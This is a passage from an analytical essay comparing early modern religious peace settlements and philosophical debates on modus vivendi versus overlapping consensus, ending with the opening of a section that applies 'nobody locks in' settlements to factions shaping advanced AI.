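The Swiss Confederation was an alliance of thirteen small states, the cantons, which also ruled some territories jointly. Its first religious peace, made in 1529, lasted just over two years. In October 1531 the Catholic cantons beat Zurich at Kappel and killed its reformer, Huldrych Zwingli. They were not strong enough to conquer Zurich and Bern, the most powerful Reformed cantons, so they offered terms.

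Under the Second Peace of Kappel, each canton kept its own religion. In the jointly ruled territories, Reformed parishes could return to Catholicism but Catholic parishes could not become Reformed. This rule favoured the victors, and the Reformed cantons resented it more as they became richer and more populous. Still, the cantons did not fight each other over religion for 125 years, and they stayed out of the Thirty Years' War.

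In 1655 the Catholic canton of Schwyz discovered a group of secret Protestants in the village of Arth. Some fled to Zurich. Schwyz executed others and refused to give up the refugees' property. Zurich and Bern declared war in January 1656, partly to change the 1531 peace terms. The Catholics defeated Bern at Villmergen, and a new peace in March left those terms largely in place.

In 1712 a dispute between the Catholic abbot of St Gallen and his largely Protestant subjects in the Toggenburg valley led to a second war. This time Zurich and Bern won. They took control of some of the joint territories from the Catholic cantons and gave the Reformed equal standing in the rest. That peace lasted until French armies overthrew the Confederation in 1798.

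### The Warsaw Confederation

Poland-Lithuania had Catholics, Orthodox Christians, Lutherans, Reformed, Jews, Muslims, and the Polish Brethren, a Protestant church that rejected the Trinity. King Sigismund II died in 1572 without an heir, and the nobles had to elect his successor. One candidate was Henri de Valois, whom many people held partly responsible for the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in France that August.

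In January 1573 more than 200 nobles of different faiths met in Warsaw and promised to keep the peace and not to use force over religion or help anyone who did. They said nothing about churches, dates or property. Jürgens and colleagues classify the Warsaw Confederation as an agreement to prevent a religious war, whereas the French and German settlements had to stop one. King Henri did not explicitly accept it, but his successor Stephen Báthory ratified it, and it remained law until 1793.

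The nobles provided no means of enforcement. For decades Protestants asked the Sejm, the Polish parliament, for an effective procedure against offenders, but they never got one. Mobs wrecked Protestant churches in Kraków and other cities, usually without serious punishment. From 1587 the kings favoured Catholics when filling offices, and many noble families returned to the Catholic Church.

Sweden invaded Poland in 1655, and much of the nobility, Catholics included, went over to the Swedish king. When the war turned against Sweden, the Polish Brethren took the blame. In 1658 the Sejm gave them three years to convert or leave, and later shortened this to two. Lutherans and Reformed Protestants could stay, but in the eighteenth century they lost the right to sit in the Sejm. The Confederation had protected nobles from one another, so a small group with few friends among the nobility could not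 rely on it.

### The Pacification of Bruck

Archduke Charles II ruled Inner Austria, which consisted of Styria, Carinthia, Carniola and some smaller Habsburg lands. He was Catholic, and under the Peace of Augsburg he could have imposed his religion. But most of his nobles were Lutheran, and their provincial assemblies, the estates, voted the taxes that paid for defence against the Ottomans. In 1576 and 1577 raiders devastated more than 150 villages in one border district alone.

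In February 1578, at Bruck an der Mur, the estates refused to discuss money until Charles dealt with religion. He promised, but only orally, to leave their consciences untroubled, and he insisted on his rights in his own towns and markets. The estates accepted the promise because the Ottomans threatened their land as much as his.

In 1579 Charles met the rulers of Bavaria and Tyrol in Munich to plan how to reverse the concessions by indirect means. In 1580 his government closed the Protestant printing presses. He also raised money through tolls, indirect taxes and loans so that he could hire soldiers without the nobles. His son Ferdinand, who later issued the Edict of Restitution as emperor, did not consider himself bound by his father's spoken promise. He expelled Protestant preachers and teachers in 1598, made townspeople convert or leave over the next few years, and extended that order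 to the nobles in 1628.

### Counting a breach

How long a settlement lasted depends on what counts as breaking it. In the table below, the first breach is the earliest year when a party used armed force over the terms or issued an order withdrawing something it had promised. Riots without official support do not count. The end is the year when a ruler cancelled the settlement, another settlement replaced its main terms, or the state that made it lost its independence or ceased to exist.

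| Settlement | Parties | What they divided or shared | Who enforced it | Who was left out | Years to first breach; to end | Cause of first breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss peace, 1531 | Catholic and Reformed cantons | Divided by canton; joint territories shared on terms that favoured Catholics | The cantons, through their assembly and arbitration | Anabaptists, and dissenters within each canton | 125; 181 | Schwyz's treatment of Protestants, and Reformed anger at the old terms |
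| Augsburg, 1555 | Emperor, Catholic and Lutheran estates | Divided by territory; some cities shared | Imperial courts and Circles | Reformed, Anabaptists | 28; 93 | An archbishop's conversion and a disputed clause |
| French edicts, 1562–1580 | Crown and Huguenots | Shared kingdom with limited Huguenot worship | Royal commissioners and often hostile courts | Other religious minorities | Under 5; under 5 | Weak crown, armed parties on both sides |
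| Warsaw, 1573 | Polish and Lithuanian nobles | Shared state, with no rules about churches | The king's oath | Peasants, and perhaps townspeople | 85; 220 | Wartime anger at a small minority |
| Bruck, 1578 | Archduke and mainly Lutheran estates | Shared duchies; archduke's towns excepted | Only the estates' control of taxes | Many townspeople and peasants | 2; 50 | Archduke's plan to withdraw concessions |
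| Nantes, 1598 | Crown and Huguenots | Shared kingdom, with Protestant worship in listed places | Crown, mixed courts, Protestant garrisons | Other religious minorities | 23; 87 | Crown's campaign against the strongholds |
| Westphalia, 1648 | Emperor, estates, France, Sweden | Divided by the position in 1624; some offices and churches shared | Courts, Diet, France and Sweden | Anabaptists, most Protestants in Habsburg lands | 49; 158 | France's Rijswijk clause for Catholics |

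The Swiss peace went longest before its first breach, followed by Warsaw and then Westphalia. Warsaw lasted longest if measured to its end date, although Protestants had lost much of what it promised long before 1793. If only a general religious war counts as a breach, Augsburg lasted 63 years, and Warsaw and Westphalia were never broken.

Some of the dates are also open to argument. In 1638 the Sejm closed the Polish Brethren's academy at Raków after students damaged a wayside cross. If that was religious persecution, the first breach of the Warsaw settlement came after 65 years. The closing of the Austrian presses in 1580 was a breach only if the archduke's promise covered printing, and its wording is too vague to tell. If it didn't, the first breach of the Bruck settlement came after 20 years.

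For a settlement meant to prevent lock-in, the breaches that matter most are those the losers cannot undo. By that standard the religious record is less bleak than the table suggests, since Protestants regained legal toleration in Austria in 1781 and in France in 1787. But the Polish Brethren never recovered as a church in Poland, and none of the people whom Louis XIV or Ferdinand drove out lived to benefit from the later laws.

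### Exhaustion

The usual explanation for the settlements is that Europeans were too exhausted to keep fighting. Felici and Imbruglia, in *A Cultural History of Tolerance*, describe the practical coexistence of religions as the result, perhaps unintended, of "weariness and violence". In the two-faction model, exhaustion raises the expected cost of a struggle, c, which makes each side more willing to accept terms.

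This fits Westphalia and Nantes, which followed wars of 30 and 36 years, but it fits the other settlements badly. The Swiss war of 1531 lasted only weeks, and the peace after it held for 125 years. Neither the Polish nobles nor the Inner Austrian estates had fought a religious war, though the Poles had just heard about the massacre in Paris, and fear of a war like the French one may have had a similar effect. France had fought seven wars by 1580 and then fought an eighth, longer than any of them.

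Exhaustion also wears off. Many of the French who went to war in 1621 were old enough to remember the fighting of the 1590s. At most, exhaustion explains why parties negotiated, not why they kept their promises afterwards.

### A balance of force

Another explanation is that settlements last while neither side expects to gain by fighting. It accounts well for Inner Austria, where the Lutherans' power lay in their control of taxes. Once Charles found other money, the concessions disappeared. It also accounts for much of the Swiss case. The Reformed cantons outgrew the terms of 1531, tried and failed to change them by force in 1656, and succeeded in 1712. The philosopher John Rawls predicted this pattern for agreements that rest on interest alone.

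The Huguenots did not need to match the crown's power at the start. They could never have conquered France, but they could inflict heavy losses on an attacker, and that was enough to protect them until a stronger king was willing to accept those losses. When Louis XIII took their strongholds, he also spared his successors those losses.

Still, several settlements survived shifts in power. Louis XIV could have revoked the Edict of Nantes when he took personal control of the government in 1661, but he did not do so until 1685. Polish Protestants held a large share of the lay seats in the Senate around 1570 and very few by the middle of the next century, but the Lutherans and the Reformed kept their legal right to exist. The religious clauses of Westphalia remained in force after Sweden, one of their two guarantors, ceased to be a great power in 1721. The normative year, which had lowered the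 stakes of religious disputes in Germany, probably helped.

Explaining a victory by the parties' strength can be circular, because historians often judge that strength by who won. The Austrian case is the best evidence because historians can see that the archduke had gained new revenues before he and his son used them.

### Stronger states

Koyama and Johnson reject the exhaustion explanation and offer an institutional one. Medieval and early modern rulers were weak, so they relied on "identity rules", which treat people differently according to their religion, rank or guild and were easy to enforce. Rulers also needed the church to legitimize their authority, and they suppressed heresy in return. As states became better at raising taxes and enforcing law ("state capacity"), they could apply general rules to everyone and no longer needed their subjects to share a faith.

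The argument is somewhat persuasive as an account of the long rise of religious freedom. Its proponents point out that in France, persecution after 1685 failed. Many forced converts returned to their old religion, officials had stopped enforcing many of the laws by the 1720s, and the crown relented in 1787.

But it does not explain why the settlements lasted. In two of the five places in the table, a government that was growing stronger destroyed the settlement. Charles II and Ferdinand needed independent revenue before they could defy their nobles, and Louis XIII needed a better army and navy to take La Rochelle. The agreements lasted longest in Switzerland, Poland and the Empire after 1648, where no central government was strong enough to impose one religion. Koyama and Johnson themselves describe Poland as a low-capacity state with little persecution.

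The political economist James Robinson raised a related objection in a reply to Koyama and Johnson's essay. The English state grew rapidly after 1688 while excluding Catholics from the throne, Parliament and public office, in some cases until the 1820s. He also asked why a ruler who no longer needed the church would want to allow religious freedom. Koyama and Johnson answered that strong institutions were necessary but not sufficient, and that an autocrat such as Louis XIV could always reverse policy.

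Their answer makes the theory easier to defend but less useful for judging whether a given settlement will last. The strength that lets a state do without religious unity may also let it impose that unity. Which happens depends on what the ruler wants and what can stop him. Hans Eicholz, another respondent, gave more weight to competition between states. Koyama and Johnson partly agreed, and mentioned that Prussia welcomed Huguenot refugees to gain an advantage over its rivals.

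### Grudging consent and ordinary neighbours

In History News Network's *Studying the 30 Years War Gives Me Hope about Our Religious Wars*, the historian Wayne te Brake identifies six main clusters of religious war between 1529 and 1651. He considers Augsburg, Nantes and Westphalia the most successful negotiated settlements. In all three, the rival groups recognised each other, all parties received guarantees of security, and there was a legal process or mediation for later disputes.

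Te Brake adds that more of these settlements failed quickly than lasted. If so, good drafting cannot explain why some lasted and others failed. He thinks settlements lasted when the people who commanded the armies or controlled their funding grudgingly consented. This fits the French edicts, which the leading Catholic nobles never accepted. The explanation is hard to test, though, because the clearest sign that a commander consented is that he stopped fighting.

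Te Brake also finds that religious peace eventually came even where one side won, as in England and the Dutch Republic. The losers accepted the dominance of another church, and the winners tolerated differences that stayed out of sight. So peace after a settlement does not prove that the settlement caused it. Some kinds of peace also would not meet the aim of a no-lock-in settlement. Te Brake counts repression, under which one church has more or less won, as a form of religious coexistence, alongside parity, integration, privilege and ad hoc tolerance.

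*Divided by faith* (Kaplan, 2007) describes how people of different confessions lived in the same towns and villages by travelling across a border to attend services, worshipping in private house chapels or sharing a church building. Towns could make these arrangements with or without a treaty, which may partly explain why peace sometimes outlasted the laws behind it. Episcopal Café's *A revisionist history of tolerance*, a summary of Kaplan's argument, reports that violence between neighbours was sporadic and often began when one group held a public ritual that offended the other. The procession at Donauwörth is an example. House chapels avoided this problem but kept the minority out of public view.

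Kaplan also argues that toleration declined between about 1550 and 1750, contrary to the popular belief that it rose steadily. Most of the settlements in the table were in force during those two centuries. A settlement could therefore keep the peace while life became harder for people of a disfavored religion, as it did for Protestants in Poland.

### A small and selected sample

The three explanations overlap in most of the table's seven rows. Westphalia followed a long war that ended in a military stalemate, and it applied in an empire with a weak centre, so we cannot tell from it which of these mattered most.

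The cases also influenced one another. Jürgens and colleagues note that Augsburg followed Swiss agreements made two decades earlier, and Westphalia confirmed Augsburg. The Warsaw nobles referred to violence in other countries. Musée protestant's *Point de vue synoptique des huit edits* (2014) describes the French edicts of 1562 to 1580 as a testing ground for Nantes, which kept the three categories of permitted worship first set out at Amboise. The drafters were mostly lawyers, as Le Mans Université's *Religious stalemate and precedence of political exit strategies* points out, and they worked from earlier lawyers' texts. The later settlements were better partly because their drafters had watched the earlier ones fail, so the fact that they lasted longer is not independent evidence that such agreements tend to last.

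People also remember the settlements that succeeded. Jürgens and colleagues chose their documents as milestones toward toleration, though they include some that failed. One of the failures is the religious peace that the Estates General of the Low Countries approved in 1578, which allowed a minority to worship publicly wherever at least 100 established residents asked for it. At least twenty cities adopted the peace, but radical Protestants soon seized several city governments and restricted Catholic worship. By early 1579 the northern and southern provinces had formed rival unions.

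Adding that peace and the Swiss one of 1529 to the table, and counting each French edict separately, gives sixteen settlements. Eight broke down within three years and ten within five. In one respect these figures overstate how often settlements failed, because eight of the sixteen come from a single French conflict with the same families on each side. They probably also leave out some failures, since truces that collapsed in a single town or province seldom get into comparative histories. Either way, the third premise is true of a minority of the agreements, and those that held usually lasted decades before the first serious breach.

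## Whether a truce of convenience can become stable

Most of the religious settlements began as truces of convenience. Catholics and Protestants signed because neither side could win without losses it was unwilling to accept, and many of them still believed that a ruler should suppress false teaching. Some of these truces failed once one side was strong enough to do without them, as the Swiss peace of 1531 eventually did, but others lasted after the balance of power that produced them had changed. Political philosophers disagree about whether rivals need moral reasons to keep such a peace, or whether interest, habit and law can be enough.

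### Two kinds of agreement

The American philosopher John Rawls gave this debate its terms. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) compares a modus vivendi, a truce that parties keep out of self-interest, to a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure that both know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each is still ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

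An overlapping consensus is agreement on political principles that each party endorses for its own moral reasons. Rawls imagines a society with three outlooks. Religious believers support freedom of worship because their account of faith leads them to toleration. Followers of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill support it because they value autonomy or individuality. A third group has no complete philosophy of life, but its members think fair cooperation between citizens normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it.

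An overlapping consensus differs from a modus vivendi in that each party would keep the terms even if it became dominant, because its reasons for accepting them do not depend on its strength. A party to a modus vivendi could not be counted on to do the same.

The wording of an agreement does not show whether the parties accept it on principle or only as a truce of convenience. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) imagines several faiths that would each impose themselves if they could, but expect their numbers to stay roughly equal. They might adopt a constitution much like the United States', with full religious liberty, and honour it only to keep the peace. By the same reasoning, the promise of "eternal" peace in the treaty of 1555 is not evidence of what the signatories would have done with larger armies.

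A group can also fail the test without wanting to rule. In Rawls's second example, citizens accept religious and political liberty only as long as their own doctrine does not lose followers or influence. If it does, they will resist the law, even though their rights are completely secure. Rawls thinks that everyone in a democracy must permanently give up the hope of changing the constitution to make their own religion dominant. The members of a no-lock-in settlement would promise something similar, but a faction could make that promise while still hoping to dominate.

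### Rawls's argument

Rawls argues that a free society can stay stable from one generation to the next only if its members reach an overlapping consensus. The argument has five steps:

1. People who live under free institutions will always disagree about the meaning and purpose of life.
2. Only the oppressive use of state power could keep them all in one religion or philosophy.
3. A democracy lasts only if a substantial majority of its politically active citizens support it willingly.
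4. Support that rests on self-interest or group interest lasts only while those interests happen to coincide.
5. Lasting support must therefore rest on moral reasons. Since citizens do not share a religion or philosophy, each of them must be able to accept the same political principles from his own point of view.

The disputed step is the fourth, because the conclusion does not follow if interests can hold people together for centuries. Rawls supports this step with the comparison to treaties and the example of sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants. He points out that both faiths thought rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so any toleration they accepted was a modus vivendi, which either would have abandoned on becoming dominant.

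The history of the settlements partly bears him out. Emperor Ferdinand II issued the Edict of Restitution when he was winning. Earlier, as archduke, he had expelled the Protestant preachers from Inner Austria, after his father had found ways to pay soldiers without the nobles' taxes. But the example assumes that everyone in a faith wanted the same thing. Most Lutheran princes stayed neutral or backed the Catholic emperor in 1618, and many rulers cared more about land and family than about heresy. A faction made up of such people may not use all the power it has.

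Rawls also limits his argument to constitutional democracies, whose citizens have inherited some three centuries of democratic thought and practice. He contrasts them with the people Thomas Hobbes addressed during England's seventeenth-century religious and political conflicts. Hobbes appealed to the fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life because he saw no other common ground between the warring parties. The estates at Augsburg were closer to Hobbes's audience than to modern citizens. So are rival governments today, which fits Rawls's use of a treaty between states as his standard example of a modus vivendi.

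The political theorist Ronald Beiner argues in *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism* that Rawls's kind of consensus becomes possible only after the religions in question have already become more liberal. He also doubts that the principles are as neutral as Rawls wants them to be. The idea that shared citizenship comes before religious ambition is itself a view about how to live, and a believer in theocracy would reject it. If Beiner is right, Rawls's theory describes where rivals might end up, but the hard part is explaining how they would get there.

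### From truce to principle

Rawls offers a conjecture about how a truce of convenience could become stable. He supposes that people first accept liberal terms as their ancestors accepted toleration after the Reformation, reluctantly and as the only alternative to endless civil war. He then asks how later generations might come to believe in those terms.

His answer starts from the observation that most people's beliefs are vague. A political principle may follow from someone's religion, be merely compatible with it, or contradict it, and few people work out which. They can therefore come to value the peace before they ask whether their doctrine allows it. If they later notice a contradiction, they may well revise the doctrine rather than give up the peace.

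Meanwhile, the institutions change how people behave. Because they fix basic rights once and for all, nobody has to fear losing them at the next election or in the next war. Public debate relies on common sense and on evidence that everyone can check, so people become less suspicious of their opponents' arguments. Citizens also get used to compromising. Rawls assumes that people will do their part in an arrangement they think fair if they are reasonably sure that others will too, and that trust grows as this cooperation continues. He suggests that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to believe that people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms are damned.

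A truce that succeeds also shows people that a society can hold together without a common religion. For centuries most people believed it could not, and they had no way of knowing otherwise until some societies tried. Beiner notes that Rawls did not think their belief unreasonable at the time.

In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published 1993), Rawls describes a stage between the truce and the full consensus, which he calls a constitutional consensus. Citizens accept certain political rights and democratic procedures as principles, without agreeing on a deeper idea of justice behind them. Groups that want to win votes then have to appeal to people outside their own faith, so they gradually develop arguments that others can accept.

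Part of Rawls's account fits Germany well. He says that people who refuse to take a dispute off the political agenda show that they are ready to revive it when their position improves. Both sides treated the disputed clauses of 1555 this way until the normative year took most of them off the agenda.

Other parts of Rawls's account fit the German case badly. Rawls starts from equal rights for every citizen, whereas the German treaties mainly protected rulers from each other. Princes and their lawyers regularly cooperated across the religious divide, but peasants who had to conform or leave did not experience fair terms that might have taught them to trust anyone.

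The timing is a greater difficulty. Pope Innocent X condemned the Peace of Westphalia in 1650. Beiner quotes a note in which Rawls says that the Catholic Church's persecuting zeal did not radically change until Vatican II (1962–1965). In a 1998 letter, printed in the expanded *Political Liberalism*, Rawls counts Catholicism since that council among the religions that can support a constitutional democracy. But the religious clauses of Westphalia had ceased to apply in 1806, more than 150 years before the council met, so agreement on principle between the churches cannot be what kept them in force. Individual Catholics may have changed their minds much earlier than their church, but for most of the period the peace must have rested largely on something else.

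### The case for modus vivendi

Several philosophers, including the British political theorist John Horton, think that Rawls made modus vivendi look weaker than it is. In *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi*, Horton (2018) describes it as a practical arrangement that is ideal for nobody but that all the parties are prepared to live with. They may accept it from self-interest, prudence, or their own moral principles. It can be long-standing and deeply embedded in institutions.

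Horton does not count a serious direct threat as a reason for accepting a modus vivendi. If one side submits only because the other would otherwise destroy it, the result is oppression. He adapts a remark by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who said that one group terrorising another is the sort of situation that politics is supposed to replace. On this view, the archduke's promise to the nobles of Inner Austria was part of a modus vivendi, but his son's expulsion of their preachers was not.

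Horton's definition is much wider than that of Rawls.

| | Modus vivendi according to Rawls | Modus vivendi according to Horton | Overlapping consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the parties keep the terms | Self-interest or group interest | Any mixture of interest, prudence and moral belief, but not serious direct threats | Moral reasons, which may differ from party to party |
| What they think of the terms | Useful for now | Second best, or worse | Right |
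| What a party does if it becomes dominant | Drops them when that pays | Depends on which of its reasons remain | Keeps them |

The wider definition changes the argument, because the fourth step in Rawls's reasoning is about support that rests on interest alone. Few people have only that motive. A Lutheran duke in 1560 might have wanted to protect his lands, spare his subjects another war and keep his word to the emperor, while believing that the Mass was idolatry. Two of those motives are moral, but neither is a belief that Catholics have a right to worship.

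These writers think peace matters morally, but they do not put it above everything else. Horton denies that people must pursue peace regardless of what they have to give up, and he accepts that a modus vivendi may be unattainable where there is too little room for compromise. He gives peace and security some priority because people need a degree of both to achieve anything else they value. Williams similarly thought that the first task of politics was to secure order, safety and the conditions of cooperation. He added that a state must be able to justify its power to the people it coerces, so a regime cannot claim to have solved the problem of disorder if it is simply another source of fear.

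John Gray, another British philosopher, thinks that people can flourish in many different ways and that nobody can rank all of these on a single scale, so no regime can claim to be right for everyone. But almost every way of life needs peace, so its followers have reason to seek terms with the rest. In *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (2018), Enzo Rossi argues that Gray's approach copes with diversity better than the more usual defences of liberalism, but gives up liberalism's special standing among kinds of government.

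That concession would not trouble rival factions, since few of them would sign a settlement that required them all to become liberals. David McCabe, an American philosopher, stays closer to liberalism. He defends liberal institutions as a compromise that people with no liberal convictions can accept as better than their realistic alternatives. Horton learned from both men, but he does not rely on Gray's view that there are many incomparable goods, and he does not think a modus vivendi has to be liberal.

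These writers also think Rawls expects too much agreement. Horton, for example, accepts the authority of the British government because voters properly elected it, although he generally dislikes it and disapproves of much that it does. He and his fellow citizens need to agree on who has the right to make laws, but not on a theory of justice. In an Islamic state or a monarchy, people would judge a government's authority by other standards. In this way a truce can produce its own standards of legitimacy, which people will still use in their arguments long after the original bargain.

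Something like this happened in the Empire after 1648. Protestants in the Palatinate and elsewhere framed their grievances as breaches of the treaty, and Catholic rulers answered in the same terms. Neither side had to think the treaty just. Horton judges whether people have accepted an arrangement partly by what they do, such as using its courts and taking part in its politics, so private objections do not put someone outside it. By this standard, Protestant estates that rejected the ecclesiastical reservation were still parties to the Peace of Augsburg while they sent envoys to the Diet and sued in the Chamber Court. Their walkout from the Diet in 1608 was a more serious breach than their rejection of the reservation.

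The philosopher Claudia Mills objects to the word "mere", which Rawls often puts before "modus vivendi". The word suggests that an arrangement rests on low motives, depends on luck, and will not last. A truce can deserve one of these criticisms without the others. The Swiss peace of 1531 rested on the result of one battle and on terms that the losers resented, but it lasted for generations. Williams thought that people who have a modus vivendi at all are already lucky, and that only someone at a distance from politics would call it "mere".

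However, because the wide definition allows any mixture of reasons, knowing that a settlement is a modus vivendi doesn't help much in predicting whether it will survive a change in power. Horton is mainly trying to interpret political life, and he does not claim to predict it. Critics also doubt how realistic his picture is. In *The Political Theory of Modus Vivendi*, Peter Jones asks how well it matches contemporary political systems, and whether the liberal theories that Horton attacks are as remote from reality as he thinks. Baiasu (2016) finds an unexpected continuity between Horton's view and that of Rawls. The two views are closer once a modus vivendi can include moral motives, but Rawls requires the parties to think the terms are right, while Horton leaves this optional.

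### What the signatories accepted

The philosopher Rainer Forst distinguishes four conceptions of toleration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They help clarify what people in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries agreed to.

| Conception | Who tolerates whom, and why | Closest example among the settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An authority lets a minority follow its beliefs, provided that the minority accepts a lower position. | The crown and the Huguenots under the Edict of Nantes |
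| Coexistence | Groups of similar strength tolerate each other because both prefer peace to conflict. | The Catholic and Lutheran estates at Augsburg |
| Respect | People reject each other's beliefs but regard each other as equals who deserve the same legal and political standing. | The Warsaw nobles, in part |
| Esteem | People see something valuable in beliefs that they do not share. | None |

A single settlement could involve several conceptions of toleration. At Augsburg the estates coexisted with each other, but a prince gave his own subjects at most permission, and often not even that. The Peace of Westphalia required "precise and mutual equality" between the estates, but they reached it through three years of hard bargaining, and each insisted on it mainly for its own protection. The treaty is best described as an agreement to coexist that used the legal form of respect. A dissenter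 whose lord let him stay and pray at home had only permission, even though the treaty now required the lord to be patient with him.

The Warsaw nobles came closer to respect because they already thought of each other as equals by birth. Their promise covered members of several churches, regardless of how many followers each church had. But the respect was for fellow nobles, and it broke down in 1658, when the Sejm ordered the Polish Brethren to convert or leave.

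A few writers of the time did argue for toleration on principle. Forst, in *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View*, credits the French Protestant Pierre Bayle with seeing the problem that Rawls later took up. Bayle was living in exile in Rotterdam when Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes. He argued that if the true church may use force, every church that believes itself true will claim the same right, and nobody can settle the quarrel by insisting that he has the truth. A Catholic or a Calvinist could accept this argument without doubting his own faith. Few rulers accepted it, but anyone who did would have passed Rawls's test, because the argument gives a dominant church as much reason for restraint as a weak one.

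### Distrust and a change of outlook

The American philosopher Richard Dees, who has written on trust and toleration in the wars of religion, argues that even people who want peace can have good reason to distrust each other. Catholics and Protestants did, since each side had persecuted when it could. Dees claims that good behaviour alone cannot end this kind of rational distrust, and that the parties' outlook must change.

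Suppose a Catholic prince thinks there is a 50% chance that his Lutheran neighbour is sincere and would keep the peace in any circumstances, and a 50% chance that he is an opportunist who would break it whenever he stood to gain. If the neighbour keeps the peace for twenty years in which he had nothing to gain by breaking it, the prince's estimate should stay at 50%, because both kinds of neighbour would have done the same.

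Now suppose the neighbour gets a real opportunity. A sincere neighbour would let it pass 95% of the time and an opportunist 20% of the time. If the neighbour lets it pass, the prince should raise his estimate to about 83% (0.95 ÷ 1.15). The figures are invented, but they illustrate why only restraint under temptation is good evidence of sincerity. A careful prince will try to deny his neighbour such opportunities, because he could lose everything if the neighbour is an opportunist. If he succeeds, he never gets the evidence that could end his distrust. His precautions may also alarm the neighbour, who has the same doubts about him.

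In Rawls's account, people cooperate, then trust each other, and then revise their doctrines. Dees instead thinks people's outlook changes before their distrust ends. He could point to the princes of 1618, who still feared attack after decades of peace. Rawls could answer that the disputed clauses and failing courts of those years were not the successful cooperation he had in mind.

There may be a middle course, testing a neighbour's restraint where little is at stake. A prince can risk finding out whether his neighbour will seize a disputed chapel, even if he cannot risk finding out whether the same neighbour would seize a bishopric. If the neighbour leaves the chapel alone, the prince has some evidence of his restraint, and courts that record such cases let others see it too. This would build trust slowly and only up to a point, since a patient opportunist would also leave chapels alone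 if that helped him seize a bishopric later.

### A dominant party that keeps its word

The theories disagree most about a party that gains power and still keeps the terms for reasons that have little to do with toleration. A Catholic elector around 1700, for example, might have the army and alliances to impose his religion on his Protestant neighbours, yet leave them alone. He may be protecting his reputation, because nobody would sign a treaty with him again if he broke this one. He may think the law of the Empire binds him, even if he thinks it a bad law. Or he may never have considered doing anything else, since his father and grandfather kept the same peace.

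Rawls counts reputation as part of a state's interest, so an elector who cares only about his good name is keeping a modus vivendi. Rawls also accepts habit and custom as real sources of loyalty, but distinguishes them from the moral allegiance he wants. The elector who obeys the law is harder to classify. If he thinks it wrong to break a promise, he has a moral reason to keep it however powerful he becomes. He then passes the test of dominance without believing that Protestants have any right to worship. Horton would call all three cases a modus vivendi and see nothing defective in them.

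The settlement model helps show when the difference matters. Suppose the elector values the settlement at 0.6 of total victory and war would cost him 0.1. He will break the terms once his chance of winning exceeds 70%. If a breach would also cost him 0.15 in reputation, the threshold rises to 85%. If his reluctance to break the law or abandon a family habit adds another 0.2, the threshold rises to 105%, so no chance of winning is high enough. An observer could not distinguish him from a ruler who believed in toleration.

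However, his restraint depends on having rivals strong enough to worry him. If he became so strong that he could win a war without losses and no longer needed anyone's good opinion, his only reasons to keep the terms would be the settlement's own value, 0.6, and his respect for law or habit, 0.2. Their total of 0.8 is less than the value of certain victory, which is 1, so he would break the terms. Law and habit would have to be worth 0.4 to him to hold him back. Reputation can support a peace among several powers, but it cannot restrain one that has beaten all the others.

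Real rulers behaved in both ways. Augustus of Saxony let his subjects remain Lutheran after he converted to Catholicism, but he had little to gain by attacking their worship. The Catholic electors of the Palatinate kept most of the rules and challenged the rest. Louis XIV did not revoke the Edict of Nantes until 1685, and a Huguenot in 1661 might reasonably have concluded that the crown had accepted it. The king's earlier restraint evidently did not come from a belief that the Huguenots had a right to stay as they were.

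Of the three, the elector who obeys the law offers the best hope of a stable truce, but his restraint depends on how firmly he believes the promise binds him. Protestants often accused Catholics of teaching that promises to heretics did not count, and the pope's condemnation of the Peace of Westphalia did not reassure them. But Catholic princes commissioned treatises defending their decision to sign, which suggests that some of them took the moral force of the promise seriously.

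### Evidence that would separate the theories

Political theorists who call themselves realists, as Horton does, often say that followers of Rawls ignore how politics works. Galston observes in *Realism in political theory* that much of this dispute depends on deep, still unclarified disagreements about facts. For religious settlements, we can say which facts would help.

How a party treats people who cannot hurt it is probably the best evidence of its motives. A party that tolerates others only to keep the peace has no reason to tolerate a small, harmless group, as one that tolerates on principle would. By this measure the German settlements rested on convenience, since both treaties left out the Anabaptists. Joseph II's toleration of Protestants in the Habsburg lands in 1781 suggests principle, because those Protestants had no army and few friends at court. But he also wanted a larger and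 more productive population, which gave him an economic reason to tolerate people who posed no threat.

A party that is waiting for its chance will probably also commit small breaches where it risks little. Louis XIV's officials were demolishing Huguenot churches with doubtful titles for years before he revoked the Edict of Nantes. A party that believes in the terms, or at least in the law, should correct such breaches when someone complains.

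Private letters and the teaching in schools and churches would show whether people had stopped believing they ought to suppress the other side. They are especially useful because a ruler's public statements about a treaty are part of his bargaining. Historians could, for example, compare the advice that Catholic councillors gave their princes in 1650 and in 1750. If it changed from "we cannot" to "we should not", that would support Rawls's account of a truce turning into principle. If it stayed at "we cannot", or became "the law does not allow it", Horton's account would fit better. The timing of any change would also help test Dees's claim, since he would expect people's outlook to change before the fear of attack faded.

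Spain in the 1960s is close to a direct trial of the test of dominance. Its 1953 agreement with the papacy recognised Catholicism as the nation's only religion, and Protestants could worship only in private. The Catholic Church was dominant there and faced no religious rival that could threaten it. In 1965 Vatican II declared that everyone had a right to religious freedom, and in 1967 the Spanish government passed a law that allowed other churches to worship in public. A dominant party had loosened its own hold after its doctrine changed, as Rawls would predict. The case is not clear-cut, because Spain's foreign ministry had already wanted better terms for Protestants to improve relations with other Western countries, and many Spanish bishops had argued against the declaration at the council.

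## What "nobody locks in" could mean for advanced AI

Rival factions could all promise not to make their own order permanent for everyone and still disagree about what they had promised. At Augsburg, a duke mainly wanted other rulers to stay out of his lands. A Lutheran subject of a Catholic abbot wanted protection from the abbot, which the duke's bargain did not give him. Proposals for advanced AI differ in similar ways, and most take one of four forms or combine several.

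| Form | What the factions agree | Closest religious example |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Each orders its own share of the world and leaves the other shares alone. | A prince's choice of religion for his territory after 1555 |
| Parity | Each can veto decisions that affect them all. | Separate deliberation in the Diet after 1648 |
| Common rules | All respect certain rights of individuals, whoever rules them. | A dissenter's right to leave, or to pray at home |
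| Postponement | Nobody makes certain lasting choices yet. | The decision in 1555 to leave open which religion was true |

### Division

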